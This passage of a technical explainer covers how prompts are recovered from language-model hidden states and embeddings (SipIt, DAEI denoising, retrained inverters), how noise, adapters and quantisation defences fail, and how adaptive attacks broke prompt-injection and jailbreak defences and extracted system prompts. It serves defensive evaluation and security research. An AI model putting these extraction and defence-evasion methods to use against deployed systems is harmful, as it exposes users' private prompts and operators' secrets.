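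If there is no match, the attacker trains a generator on the recorded pairs. A small network converts the hidden states to the size that a translation model expects, and that model translates them into the prompt. This attack reached an F1 of 82 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens.

The generator needs training texts similar to the victim's, while the search methods need no examples. A hospital's clinical notes might therefore be safer from an auditor who has only general text to train a generator on than from a server that has the model's weights and can run a search.

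### What the injectivity theorem proves

A function is *injective* if it never gives the same output for two different inputs. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the mapping from prompts to hidden states is injective in decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models. According to the summary in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, a model with standard random starting weights is "almost surely" injective, meaning that the probability of two different prompts producing the same hidden state is zero. Training by gradient steps does not change this. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared billions of pairs of hidden states from six models and found no identical pairs.

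The *SipIt* attack recovers the prompt one token at a time. The hidden state at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. An attacker who has the hidden state at every position can therefore find the first token by testing candidates against the first hidden state, then keep that token fixed while finding the second, and so on. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, recovering a 100-token prompt takes at most 3.2 million tests, even though there are 32,000¹⁰⁰ possible prompts.

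In Fan and Wang's comparison on shortened prompts, SipIt and ActInv both recovered about 99.7% of tokens. SipIt took 4.9 minutes per prompt and ActInv took 0.8. With Gaussian noise on the hidden states, both still recovered about 91%.

The theorem assumes that the attacker has the exact hidden state, so it does not apply once the sender adds noise or rounds the numbers. It also guarantees only that two different prompts give different vectors, not that the vectors are far apart. If the vectors differed only in the tenth decimal place, the theorem would still hold, but a tiny amount of noise could hide the difference.

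Injectivity also does not make every hidden state easy to invert in practice. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* trained two networks to recover 32-token texts from GPT-2. One received only the last token's hidden state and recovered none of the texts exactly, although the theorem implies that this vector identifies the text. The other received all 32 hidden states and recovered 94% exactly. A split model sends the full set, so the second result is closer to what a server could do.

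### How much noise the model can tolerate

Noorbakhsh and colleagues measured how random noise affects both the attacker and the model. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the hidden states that Llama-2 7B produced for airline reviews from the website Skytrax.

| σ | Tokens recovered | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.0% | 17.6 |
| 0.05 | 84.1% | 17.8 |
| 0.1 | 83.5% | 18.9 |
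| 0.2 | 79.3% | 75.2 |
| 0.5 | 31.5% | 2,958 |
| 1 | 2.0% | 6,961 |

Noise up to 0.1 has almost no effect on token recovery or perplexity. At 0.2, token recovery falls by less than five percentage points, but perplexity more than quadruples. At 0.5, the attacker still recovers nearly a third of the tokens, while perplexity is almost 3,000. No setting in the table gives both useful privacy and a usable model. The results on clinical notes follow the same pattern, with 88% of tokens recovered at 0.2 and 28% at 0.5, where perplexity is about 3,900.

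The attacker tolerates so much noise because a hidden state has thousands of numbers. Suppose the hidden states for two possible tokens differ by 0.05 in each of 4,096 numbers. Noise with a σ of 0.2 is four times larger than each difference, but the distance between the two vectors is 0.05 × √4,096 = 3.2, and the noise moves the observed vector along the line between them by only about 0.2. The wrong token would look closer only if the noise moved the vector more than halfway, or 1.6. That is eight standard deviations, so it essentially never happens.

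At a σ of 0.5, the halfway point between the right token and another token is only 3.2 standard deviations away. Noise that large in the wrong direction occurs about once in 1,500 comparisons. If all 32,000 tokens were equally far from the right one, about 22 of them would, on average, be closer to the noisy vector than the right token is. This helps explain why recovery barely changes at first and then collapses.

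The model suffers earlier, probably because the server's layers process the noise along with the signal and have never been trained to remove it.

The exact figures are uncertain. Elsewhere in the same paper, for the same model and dataset, a σ of 0.1 leaves 76.4% of tokens recoverable at a perplexity of 46, compared with 32.9 for the undefended model. Noorbakhsh and colleagues do not explain the difference, but in both sets of results the noise severely damages the model before the attack fails.

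The effect of a given σ also varies between models. Fan and Wang's strongest noise setting, σ = 1, cut ActInv's precision on general questions to 4% on Qwen3-0.6B but only to 79% on Falcon3-1B, probably because Falcon's hidden states contain larger numbers. In one example with that setting, the attack returned gibberish, but the model's answer was also unrelated to the question. When asked why some people enjoy horror films and roller coasters, it discussed whether an investment would be profitable.

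### A bottleneck trained against an attacker

Noorbakhsh and colleagues propose replacing the noise with *privacy adapters*. After each of the phone's four layers, an adapter compresses the hidden state from 4,096 numbers to 256, then expands it back to 4,096. The expanded vector replaces the original hidden state, whereas the modules that failed against a freshly trained attacker only added a correction to the original.

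The adapters train in competition with a network that tries to identify each token. For every update to the adapters, the adversary gets three. The adapters minimise

loss = −λ · (adversary's error) + (1 − λ) · (model's error in predicting the next token)

where λ sets the importance of privacy. A λ of 0 trains only for good predictions, and a higher value rewards the adapters more for confusing the adversary. The model's own weights do not change. On a small computer like those in edge devices, the adapters made inference 6% to 8% slower.

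The table gives the results for Llama-2 7B with λ = 0.5. The middle two columns show the share of tokens recovered by the adversary used in training and by a classifier trained from scratch on the protected vectors.

| Text | Perplexity | Training adversary | New classifier | Constrained optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline reviews | 34 → 90 | 91% → 51% | 92% → 63% | 90% → 47% |
| Clinical notes | 26 → 60 | 87% → 51% | 89% → 54% | 86% → 48% |
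| Court documents | 8 → 12 | 96% → 51% | 97% → 54% | 94% → 46% |

The adapters worked best on court documents, where they nearly halved recovery while raising perplexity by about half. On airline reviews, perplexity rose almost threefold and the new classifier still recovered 63% of tokens.

The paper's comparison with other defences makes the adapters look better than this. It lists 51% as the new classifier's result on all three datasets, but those figures match the training adversary's. With the correct figure of 63% for airline reviews, the adapters do almost no better than Laplace noise (random noise with more extreme values than Gaussian noise), which left 65% recoverable at a perplexity of 75 in the same comparison. The adapters still do clearly better on court documents, where Laplace noise left 86% recoverable at a perplexity of 17.

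The narrow bottleneck does little by itself to protect the prompt. Identifying one token out of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, which 256 numbers can easily encode. Noorbakhsh and colleagues derive a limit on leakage from the bottleneck's size, but at 256 numbers the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees no protection. In their tests on the airline reviews, ordinary linear compression to 256 dimensions left 87% of tokens recoverable, compared with 88% without a defence. The protection must therefore come mainly from training against the adversary, so the strength of that adversary matters.

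Noorbakhsh and colleagues did test adaptive attackers, including one that knows all the adapters' weights. At a λ of 0.9 on clinical notes, the new classifier recovered 35% of tokens, while the training adversary recovered 12.5%. The adapters had hidden some information from the training adversary without removing it, though much less than the earlier modules had.

Their classifiers are limited, however, because each predicts a token only from the vector at its own position. Noorbakhsh and colleagues leave testing an attacker that reads the whole sequence to future work. Such an attacker could infer missing tokens from context, and the adapters leave plenty of it. Even at a λ of 0.9, at least 88% of common words and punctuation marks remained recoverable, compared with 54% to 58% of all other tokens.

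In one published example, with a λ of 0.3, a question about "prostatitis" came back as one about "proingitis", which a language model might easily correct. Another question, about patients with "Gangrene", came back as one about individuals with "gangrene", which the evaluation counts as protected because the capital letter is missing. Other details were lost. A route between two airports became "LAX-G and", and a birth year and city in a court document became fragments. All the tests used texts of at most 32 tokens, so longer prompts might help an attacker more.

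### Rounding the numbers

*Quantisation* stores each number with fewer bits. Rounding hidden states to four bits per number, which allows only 16 different values, may not hide a prompt. A vector of 4,096 four-bit numbers can still carry 16,384 bits, about a thousand times what is needed to identify a token.

The effect of rounding depends on the size of the error. If the numbers lie between −1 and 1, the 16 values are 0.13 apart and the typical error is about 0.04. If one unusually large number widens the range to between −15 and 15, the values are 2 apart and the typical error is about 0.58. Judging by the Skytrax test, the first error would be too small to matter to either side, while the second would ruin the model. Two studies that both use four bits can therefore reach opposite conclusions if one sets the range for a whole vector and the other sets it separately for small groups of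 numbers.

They may also round different things. When Ye and colleagues compressed Llama-2's weights to four bits, their inverter, which works from the model's output text, remained effective. Rounding the weights changes the calculation slightly, but the phone can still send its hidden states in full detail, and an attacker with the same compressed model can run the search as before. Rounding the hidden states themselves removes detail from what the attacker sees.

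Dong and colleagues tested four defences: quantisation, dropout (which randomly sets some numbers to zero) and two kinds of noise. They conclude that none fully prevents inversion, and that stopping the attack they run without the weights greatly reduces the model's usefulness. A defender should therefore test the exact rounding scheme, including how it sets the range, and not rely on the number of bits.

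### Noise that spares the predictions

Random noise perturbs every direction in a hidden state equally, but the model's predictions depend on some directions much more than others. A defender could put most of the noise in directions that barely affect its predictions. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* studies whether this gives a better compromise between privacy and accuracy.

The sensitivity of the predictions to direction i is its *Fisher information*, Fᵢ. If the noise in each direction is independent, with variance vᵢ, and small, the expected change in the predictions is about

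KL ≈ ½ Σ Fᵢ vᵢ

measured in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. Take a hidden state with two numbers, where F is 100 for the first and 1 for the second, and allow a change of 1 nat. Equal noise on both can have a standard deviation of only 0.14. If all the noise goes on the second number, its standard deviation can be 1.41, ten times as much.

If an attacker adds up the squared differences between the noisy vector and each candidate's vector, the noise in the second number will mislead them. But an attacker who knows the variance of the noise in each direction can divide each squared difference by that variance. The comparison then ignores the second number and uses the first, which has no noise.

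In a test on Mistral-7B with the shaped noise, an attacker who didn't know its shape found the right text among 500 in 7% of cases, compared with 93% to 95% for other noise that changed the predictions equally. Once the attacker knew the shape, the success rate rose to 100%. Even the 7% result required a large change in the predictions, about 7 nats. For comparison, replacing GPT-2's predictions with an even guess among its 50,257 tokens would change them by at most 10.8 nats.

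The study then looked for any kind of Gaussian noise that gave moderate privacy and moderate utility. It tried 1,536 settings on five models and several layers. To qualify, a setting had to meet two conditions:

- The model's most likely next token stayed the same at least half the time.
- The best matching attacker picked the right text from 50,000 candidates at most half the time.

No setting met both conditions, even though they are lenient. Few people would use an assistant that changed half its words or trust a defence that failed half the time. When the study lowered the first condition to 20%, still no setting met both. At 10%, three did, all on early layers of the smallest GPT-2 model.

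A short argument explains part of this result. Measure every direction in units that affect the predictions equally. A total budget of K nats then allows a total noise variance of 2K, shared among d directions, so at least one direction gets no more than 2K/d. A difference of size ρ in that direction has a squared signal-to-noise ratio of at least

ρ² · d / (2K)

With 4,096 directions, a budget of 1 nat and a difference of 1, the ratio is 2,048, so the difference is about 45 times the standard deviation of the noise. The more dimensions the hidden state has, the easier it is to detect a difference in the weakest direction. Real prompts may not differ in that direction, though, so the argument shows that no guarantee can cover every possible difference, but it doesn't prove that every real prompt is exposed. The evidence about real texts is that all 1,536 settings failed.

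The best design against matching attackers gives each number in the vector a noise variance proportional to 1/Fᵢ, so that the noise on each number disturbs the model's output equally. In the two-number example, the standard deviations would be 0.1 and 1. At its strongest setting, this *inverse-Fisher* noise kept the attackers' success rate at or below 0.1% for all 32 combinations of model and layer.

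It also withstood the network that reads all 32 hidden states of a text. The researchers retrained that network for each kind of noise.

| Noise on GPT-2's hidden states | Texts recovered exactly | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| Equal in every direction, σ = 5 | 22.6% | 95.3% |
| Inverse-Fisher, σ = 5 | 0% | 1.1% |

The table does not compare the two kinds of noise at equal damage to the model's predictions. The inverse-Fisher design scales σ differently for each number in the vector. The paper estimates the damage as dσ²/2, which is 9,600 nats for GPT-2's 768 numbers at σ = 5. This formula is accurate only for small changes, so the figure is not a real measurement, but noise this large almost certainly destroys the predictions. The attack fails here because almost nothing useful is left in the vector.

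Noise chosen to stop a matching attacker may do little against a trained network. The theory recommends one noise design against an informed matching attacker, but that design reduced the accuracy of the network that reads only the last hidden state by a factor of 1.4. The reduction was small because much of the noise fell in directions that the network did not use.

PriPert, a defence by Fan and Wang, chooses each perturbation to cause the largest possible error in a reconstruction while changing the server's output as little as possible. In the example about horror films, its strongest setting reduced ActInv's reconstruction to gibberish while the model still gave a sensible answer. At the next-strongest setting, the recovered text still contained phrases such as "enjoy the sensation" and "roller coast", enough to guess the subject. ActInv looks for an input that reproduces the perturbed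 vectors as they are, but an attacker who knows how PriPert chooses its perturbations could look for an input and a perturbation that together produce those vectors.

Changing the model itself might leave more room for noise. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* trained a *split-memory transformer*, which divides each hidden state into a narrow part that determines the output and a wide part that stores other information. With 90 million parameters, it met both conditions that the ordinary models had failed. But the first condition compares a model's predictions with noise to its own predictions without noise, and the split-memory models predicted much worse even without noise. Their perplexity ranged from about 330 to 440, compared with about 69 for the ordinary model of the same size.

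### Removing noise from an embedding

Noise seems to work better on embeddings. The standard attack, Vec2Text, guesses the text, then repeatedly embeds the guess, compares the result with the target embedding and revises the guess. Earlier studies found that Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.01 severely weakened Vec2Text while hardly affecting search results.

*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui et al., 2026) argues that those studies tested the wrong attacker. It explains that Vec2Text fails when the service adds fresh noise to every embedding, because both the target and the embedding of the guess are then noisy. For an embedding of 768 numbers, the noise has a typical length of 0.28 in each vector and 0.39 in the difference between them. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks but the noise does not, so Vec2Text starts revising the text to match the noise.

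Their attack, DAEI, removes some of the noise before inversion. The attacker can query the embedding service but has only noisy vectors. A *denoiser*, a network that estimates the clean vector from the noisy one, would normally need clean vectors to learn from. DAEI avoids this with *Stein's unbiased risk estimate*, a formula from 1981 that estimates the denoiser's error without them:

estimated error = ‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² · div h(y) − dσ²

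Here y is the noisy vector, h(y) is the denoiser's output, and d is the number of dimensions. div h(y) adds up how strongly each coordinate of the output responds to changes in the same coordinate of the input.

A simple denoiser shows why this works. Suppose the clean numbers have an average square of 3 and the noise has a variance of 1, so the noisy numbers have an average square of 4. The denoiser multiplies every number by a. The estimated error per number is then

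4(1 − a)² + 2a − 1

which is smallest when a is 0.75, where it equals 0.75. The true average error at that setting is also 0.75, compared with 1 for the untreated vector. The attacker has found the best multiplier without seeing a single clean number.

DAEI uses a neural network as the denoiser and trains in four stages:

1. The denoiser learns from noisy vectors using the formula.
2. An inverter learns to write the original text from denoised vectors.
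3. The two networks train together, so the denoiser learns to preserve what the inverter needs.
4. A corrector learns to revise guesses, using denoised versions of both the target and the guess.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on two embedding models, GTR-base and GTE-base, using texts of up to 32 tokens.

| Attack | GTR-base: BLEU | Token F1 | GTE-base: BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
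| Vec2Text, no noise | 63 | 87 | 44 | 76 |
| Vec2Text trained on clean vectors, tested on noisy ones | 13 | 50 | 8 | 32 |
| Vec2Text trained on noisy vectors | 19 | 58 | 12 | 40 |
| DAEI | 49 | 77 | 32 | 63 |

On GTR-base, noise cut the unadapted attack's BLEU score from 63 to 13. Retraining the same attack raised the score only to 19, but an attack designed around the noise reached 49, more than three-quarters of the score without any defence. A defender who tested only the first two attacks would overestimate the protection that noise gives.

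The denoiser improved inversion without restoring the vectors very accurately. In the first stage, it reduced the squared error on GTR-base by only 29%, yet using it with an inverter raised BLEU from 19 to 36. Training the two together produced most of the remaining gain, even though it made the denoiser slightly less accurate.

DAEI also worked on texts unlike its training data. On a collection of toxic prompts, it scored 72 BLEU, compared with 21 for the retrained Vec2Text and close to the 81 achieved without noise. On news articles it scored only 8, but Vec2Text scored only 10 on them without noise.

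Keeping the noise level secret would not help much. An attacker can estimate σ to within about 1% by submitting the same text ten times and measuring how much the returned vectors vary. DAEI does not need a close estimate. It still had a BLEU of 40 when it was trained with a σ of 0.01 and the service used 0.02. More noise would weaken it further, but would also make the embeddings worse for search.

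The results may understate the danger because Wang and colleagues do not let the attacker train on clean vectors. A real attacker who can repeat queries could average the vectors returned for each text to get nearly clean training examples, and could remove most of the noise from the guess's embedding in the same way. A service could prevent this by always returning the same noisy vector for the same text, although the attacker could still use DAEI.

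TextCrafter, a defence from 2025, uses optimisation to calibrate its noise instead of spreading it evenly. DAEI's formula assumes independent Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction, so it could not be applied to TextCrafter unchanged. But an attacker with access to the service could still collect protected vectors for known texts and train a new denoiser on them. Wang and colleagues tested only evenly spread Gaussian noise, so their results do not show how well TextCrafter would withstand such an attack.

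## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

DAEI recovered text from noisy embeddings because its designers knew what kind of noise the service added. Attackers can use the same kind of knowledge against any defence they can read about or study by using the service. An attack built before the defence existed represents only an attacker who knows nothing about it.

Testing a defence with an attack designed without knowledge of it usually overstates the protection. The attack wasn't built for perturbed outputs, so it can fail even when they still contain all the information about the prompt. Defenders also tend to have the attack at hand during development and adjust the defence until that attack fails.

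A better test of a perturbation follows Kerckhoffs's principle and assumes that the attacker knows the algorithm and the noise level, but not the random numbers behind a particular output. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, add that evaluators should not artificially limit the attacker's computing power. They argue that a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours lacks the kind of security that cryptography gets from hard computations.

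### Lessons from research on other attacks

Researchers first learned this from *adversarial examples*, which are inputs with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Attackers usually find these changes by following gradients. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value in a picture to the nearest multiple of 16 before the classifier processes it. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow. Adversarial examples still exist, though, and an attacker can look for them by calculating the gradient as if there were no rounding.

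In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on disrupting the attacker's gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, report that defences that add random noise inside a network often do this too. They also found that a list of five warning signs, which researchers had begun to treat as a sufficient test for gradient disruption, does not cover every case.

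Even an adaptive test can miss attacks that would break a defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose creators had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, so they concluded that an evaluator has to design the attack for each defence.

Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness in defences against prompt injection and *jailbreaks*, in which a user gets a model to break its own rules. Most earlier tests had used fixed lists of malicious prompts or general-purpose attacks run with little computing power. They adapted their attacks to 12 defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original tests of most of these defences had found success rates near zero. The success rate against one defence, Meta SecAlign, rose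 from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with adapted ones.

Knowing the defence helped the attacker in a test of MELON, which detects injections by running the model twice and comparing its actions. An automated search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its design and code. On a selected set of tasks and defences, the search succeeded in 69% of cases, while participants in a public competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

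These figures don't predict how often prompt inversion will succeed. Many different inputs can make a model misbehave, but inversion has to recover a particular input, and a defence may have removed the information needed to do that. For example, when Morris and colleagues gave an inverter only ten token probabilities, it did little better than guess common kinds of prompt, even after retraining. When an adaptive attack fails, the evaluator therefore has to tell whether the defence worked or the attack was weak.

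### Four ways a perturbation fails

The attacker's simplest response to a perturbation is to run their own prompts through the protected system, or through a copy of the defence, and train a new inverter on the results. If a service adds 5 to every number it returns, an inverter trained on the original numbers will fail, but a new one can learn to subtract 5. Retraining restored most of the effectiveness of the attack that PromptShield was meant to stop.

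In *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026) reconstructed the pictures a neural network was processing from power measurements taken elsewhere on the same chip. As a defence, they replaced each colour value with a similar one that has a different number of ones in binary, which changes the power use. The replacements were the same for every picture, so an attacker could apply them to training pictures. Retraining on these improved every attack model they tested at the strongest setting, and the defence reduced the legitimate classifier's accuracy more than the attacker's.

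Etim and colleagues conclude that a robust defence needs changes that are random or depend on the input. But depending on the input is not enough. The modules that Noorbakhsh and colleagues tested calculated a separate correction for each hidden state and still failed against a newly trained attacker.

Retraining cannot recover information that the perturbation has removed. If the service rounds every number to the nearest 10, no inverter can tell 12 from 14. To retrain, an attacker also needs examples of protected outputs whose prompts they know. A secret key could prevent them from making these examples on their own computer, but they could still collect them if they can send prompts to the service.

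When the noise is random, an attacker can reduce it by averaging repeated outputs for the same prompt. A limit on requests per account would not prevent this if the attacker can open several accounts. Averaging doesn't work if the attacker sees only one output for the prompt, or if the service always adds the same noise to the same output and the attacker cannot obtain a nearly identical output with new noise. Averaging also does not remove a constant shift, although retraining may.

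An attacker can also switch to a model that the perturbation doesn't fool, as Zhao and colleagues did when they replaced the captioning model that PromptGuard targeted. Switching doesn't particularly help against truncation or random noise, because neither targets a specific model. It would also fail if one perturbation fooled every available model. Even then, if people can't see the perturbation in a picture, the attacker can describe the picture themselves.

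An attacker who knows the defence can also read information that the perturbation must leave intact to keep the output useful. A reply about a drug's side effects has to make clear which drug it means, so paraphrasing the reply won't hide the drug. If a defender puts most of the noise in the directions of a hidden state that hardly affect the model's predictions, the attacker can read the other directions. A defence can block this attack when the output is just as useful without the secret. For example, a patient's name usually makes no difference to the correct answer about side effects, so a defence could remove every trace of it without making the answer worse.

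### The order of the tests

An evaluator can test a defence in six steps:

1. *Fix the threat model.* Record what the attacker sees, how many queries they can send, what they know about the model and the defence, and what counts as a leak. Deciding this after the tests makes it too easy to rule out whichever attack succeeded.
2. *Reproduce the attack without the defence.* If a published attack recovers 40% of prompts and the evaluator's version recovers 15%, a low score against the defence could be due to a mistake in the evaluator's version.
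3. *Run the same attack on protected outputs.* This measures protection against an attacker who is unaware of the defence.
4. *Retrain the attack with the defence in place.* Use at least as much data and training time as for the original attack. If the attack searches for a matching input instead of learning from examples, include the defence in the calculation that it tries to match.
5. *Vary the attack's settings in combination.* Try different learning rates, starting points and measures of error together. Add averaging, other models and other types of attack wherever the threat model allows them.
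6. *Plot leakage against utility.* Repeat the tests at several strengths of the defence, and plot the best attack's result at each one.

Suppose an attack recovers 40% of prompts without a defence, 5% when run unchanged on protected outputs, and 30% after retraining. The defence seemed to reduce recovery by 35 percentage points, but it reduces recovery by only 10 points against the retrained attack. If the retrained attack had recovered less than 5%, the evaluator should still report 5%, because an attacker can always use the original version.

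The evaluator can also use the plot to check the attack. As they weaken the defence, recovery should rise towards 40%. If the adaptive attack still fails when the defence is almost off, the attack is probably faulty.

The plot should include a simple alternative defence, such as truncation or plain random noise, to show whether the proposed defence does any better. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) studied five defences meant to hide whether a record was in a model's training data, and found that earlier tests had understated the leakage by about a factor of ten. Those tests had used weak attacks, overlooked the most vulnerable records, and left out a comparison with *differential privacy*, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. None of the five defences could compete with well-tuned differential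 privacy, even though its noise was too weak to give a meaningful mathematical guarantee.

Evaluators should also read some of the recovered prompts. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand, because an automated scoring model can make mistakes or be fooled. A person might also notice that a recovered prompt with a low score reveals the secret.

### An adaptive test that missed a weakness

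The fifth step calls for combinations of settings because changing one setting at a time can miss a weakness. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) tests attacks that reconstruct the faces in a face-recognition model's training data. These attacks are model inversion in the older sense, so the results do not measure the risk to prompts.

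The starting point was the Plug & Play Attack, which uses an image generator that turns a list of numbers into a face. The attack adjusts the numbers over 50 steps to raise the recognition model's confidence that the face belongs to a chosen person. A separate classifier then checks whether it can identify that person in the final image.

One defence they tested was *negative label smoothing* (NegLS), proposed in *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2023). A recognition model normally trains towards a target such as (1, 0, 0), where the 1 marks the correct person. With a smoothing factor of −0.3, the target becomes (1.2, −0.1, −0.1), which also penalises any confidence in the wrong people. Struppek and colleagues used a factor of −0.05. The model became overconfident, and the gradients that guide the attack kept changing direction.

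On FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs, NegLS reduced the attack's success rate from 94.3% to 14.3%, while the model's accuracy fell only from 94.9% to 91.5%. Struppek and colleagues then tried to break their defence by changing one setting of the attack at a time.

| Change to the attack | Success rate against NegLS |
|---|---|
| None | 14.3% |
| More starting points | 19.2% |
| Learning rate ten times lower | 2.7% |
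| Learning rate ten times higher | 19.4% |
| Cross-entropy as the measure of error | 23.6% |
| Identity loss as the measure of error | 22.8% |
| Extra penalty for unrealistic faces | 12.0% |

None of these changes raised the success rate above 24%, so the defence appeared to withstand an informed attacker. But the table covers only seven of the 36 possible combinations of settings: two numbers of starting points, three learning rates, three measures of error, and the extra penalty on or off. Struppek and colleagues noted that these attacks take a lot of time and computing power, and left open whether someone could adapt them better.

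Smith and colleagues tried the higher learning rate with cross-entropy, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the target. They also tried it with a version of cross-entropy that uses negative smoothing, an idea they took from the defence. The table gives the success rates on the ResNet-152 model. The starting figure differs slightly from the earlier 14.3% because Smith and colleagues trained their own NegLS models.

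| Photographs and defence | Standard attack | Higher rate, cross-entropy | Higher rate, negative smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, no defence | 82.3% | 86.1% | 96.9% |
| FaceScrub, NegLS | 10.5% | 46.7% | 69.2% |
| CelebA, no defence | 45.9% | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| CelebA, NegLS | 34.0% | 25.0% | 35.9% |

On FaceScrub, combining two changes that Struppek and colleagues had tested separately raised the attack's success rate to 46.7%. The best result, 69.2%, needed a measure of error that they had not tried. An evaluator who ran all 36 combinations would therefore have found a serious weakness but underestimated it.

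Smith and colleagues also examined the gradients that the standard attack received from the NegLS model. These visibly traced the eyes, nose and mouth, so the attack's low success rate of 10.5% came from making poor use of the information available.

NegLS still gave some protection. A fair comparison uses the best attack on each model, which succeeded 96.9% of the time without the defence and 69.2% with it. On CelebA, another collection of celebrity photographs, the adaptive attacks barely improved on the standard one against NegLS, but one of them did much better on the undefended model. The defence therefore looks better on CelebA under adaptive testing, roughly halving the success rate, though nobody may yet have found the right attack settings for the defended model.

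The same changes helped against most other defences. On ResNet-152, they raised the success rate for 25 of 26 pairs of model and photograph collection. They worked less well with a different attack, IF-GMI. They did not improve it for ten of 13 models, but they raised its success rate against NegLS from 8.7% to 53.2%. An evaluator cannot assume that settings that improve one attack will improve another.

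The scores also depended on the classifier that judged the pictures. Smith and colleagues trained a second judge to withstand adversarial examples. For one recognition model with similar training, the standard judge identified the right person in 43% of the reconstructions and the second judge in 90% of them. For the undefended FaceScrub model, the figures were 82% for the standard judge and 46% for the second. Neither judge is necessarily right, so an evaluator should use more than one.

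### What 0 recoveries in 500 prompts can rule out

Suppose that the best adaptive attack recovers none of 500 test prompts exactly. If its true success rate is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰

If the true recovery rate were 0.1%, an evaluator would see no recoveries in about 61% of such tests. At 0.6%, this would happen in about 5% of them. A test with no recoveries therefore rules out rates above about 0.6% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. A service that handles 100,000 prompts a day could still expose up to about 600 of them.

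If an attack recovers none of the prompts tested, an evaluator can quickly estimate the upper limit on its recovery rate by dividing 3 by the number of prompts. A limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 prompts.

The same calculation matters when comparing attacks. In tests by Ye and colleagues, Inv2A recovered two of 500 system prompts exactly and output2prompt recovered none. If output2prompt's true rate were also 0.4%, it would still recover none in about 13% of such tests.

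A small test is only weak evidence that a defence works. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested a set of prompt-injection detectors on 20 inputs designed to evade one of them. That detector missed all 20, but the full set caught them all. A true miss rate of up to about 14% for the full set would still be consistent with this result. An attack designed to evade the whole set, rather than one detector, might also do better.

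The limit of 0.6% depends on several conditions:

- The test prompts have to be a random sample of the prompts that the service handles. Five hundred short, general questions give no such limit for medical notes.
- The results have to be independent. Fifty replies to each of ten system prompts make 500 tests but cover only ten secrets.
- The limit is for the whole sample. If only 40 of the prompts contain an account number, no recoveries among those 40 still allows a rate of about 7%.
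- The limit is for the attack tested. A better attack could have a much higher success rate on the same prompts.

The result also doesn't measure partial recovery. An attack could recover the name of the drug in all 500 prompts, get one other word wrong each time, and still have an exact-match score of zero. The evaluator therefore needs to count recovered names, numbers and other secrets separately, and set a limit for that count.

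### Reporting an attack that failed

Nasr and colleagues point out that experiments cannot prove a defence is robust. The most an evaluator can do is try hard to break it and fail. But a result like Smith and colleagues' 69.2% does show that at least that much leaks.

A report of a failed attack should therefore describe the attempt in enough detail for readers to judge how hard the evaluator tried. For example, it might read:

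We tested an attacker who sees one reply, knows the defence and can train on 50,000 protected replies. The best of 36 attack configurations recovered none of 500 randomly chosen customer prompts exactly (95% upper limit of 0.6%). It recovered the product name in 60 prompts, while guessing without the reply recovered it in 55. Without the defence, the same attack recovered 200 prompts exactly. We did not test an attacker who can collect several replies to the same prompt.

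The comparison with guessing shows that the attack extracted little information about product names from the replies. The result without the defence shows that the attack can work, and another evaluator could test the gap described in the last sentence. This evidence does not support the much broader claim that the defence prevents prompt inversion.

The report should also list the settings that failed and the computing time spent on them, so that others can try something different. Nasr and colleagues recommend publishing the code and giving people an easy way to attack the defence. If someone later finds a better attack, the evaluator should run it and replace the old result.

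## Protections that do not rely on perturbing outputs

The defences described so far change what the attacker sees. A company can instead change what it puts in the prompt, or prevent the server that runs the model from reading the prompt.

### Keeping secrets out of the prompt

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or rely on it for security. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* recommends keeping access keys, passwords, user roles and permissions in systems that the model cannot reach directly.

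The travel planner did not need the mapping service's key in its prompt. The model could write a request for a route between two places, and ordinary software could add the key and call the service. Someone who extracted the prompt would learn that the planner uses maps, but would not get the key.

The same applies to access rules. OWASP gives the example of a bank chatbot whose prompt limits transactions to $5,000 a day. If only the chatbot enforces the limit, a customer who learns of it can try to get the chatbot to ignore it, but knowing the limit is of little use if the payment system enforces it. OWASP therefore recommends enforcing such rules in predictable, auditable code. Yang and colleagues mention a flaw in the Windsurf agent that let attackers use details from a leaked prompt to misuse a poorly protected tool and copy configuration files.

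OWASP published a new edition of its risk list on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that this edition renames the entry "hidden context exposure" and extends it to anything hidden from users that an attacker can get the model to reveal.

Following this advice limits the damage from a leak but does not prevent one. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a study by Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025) that found 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs were vulnerable to extraction. A developer also cannot remove instructions that the model has to follow. The tutoring service's teaching rules, for example, have to reach the model in some form.

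### Prompt obfuscation

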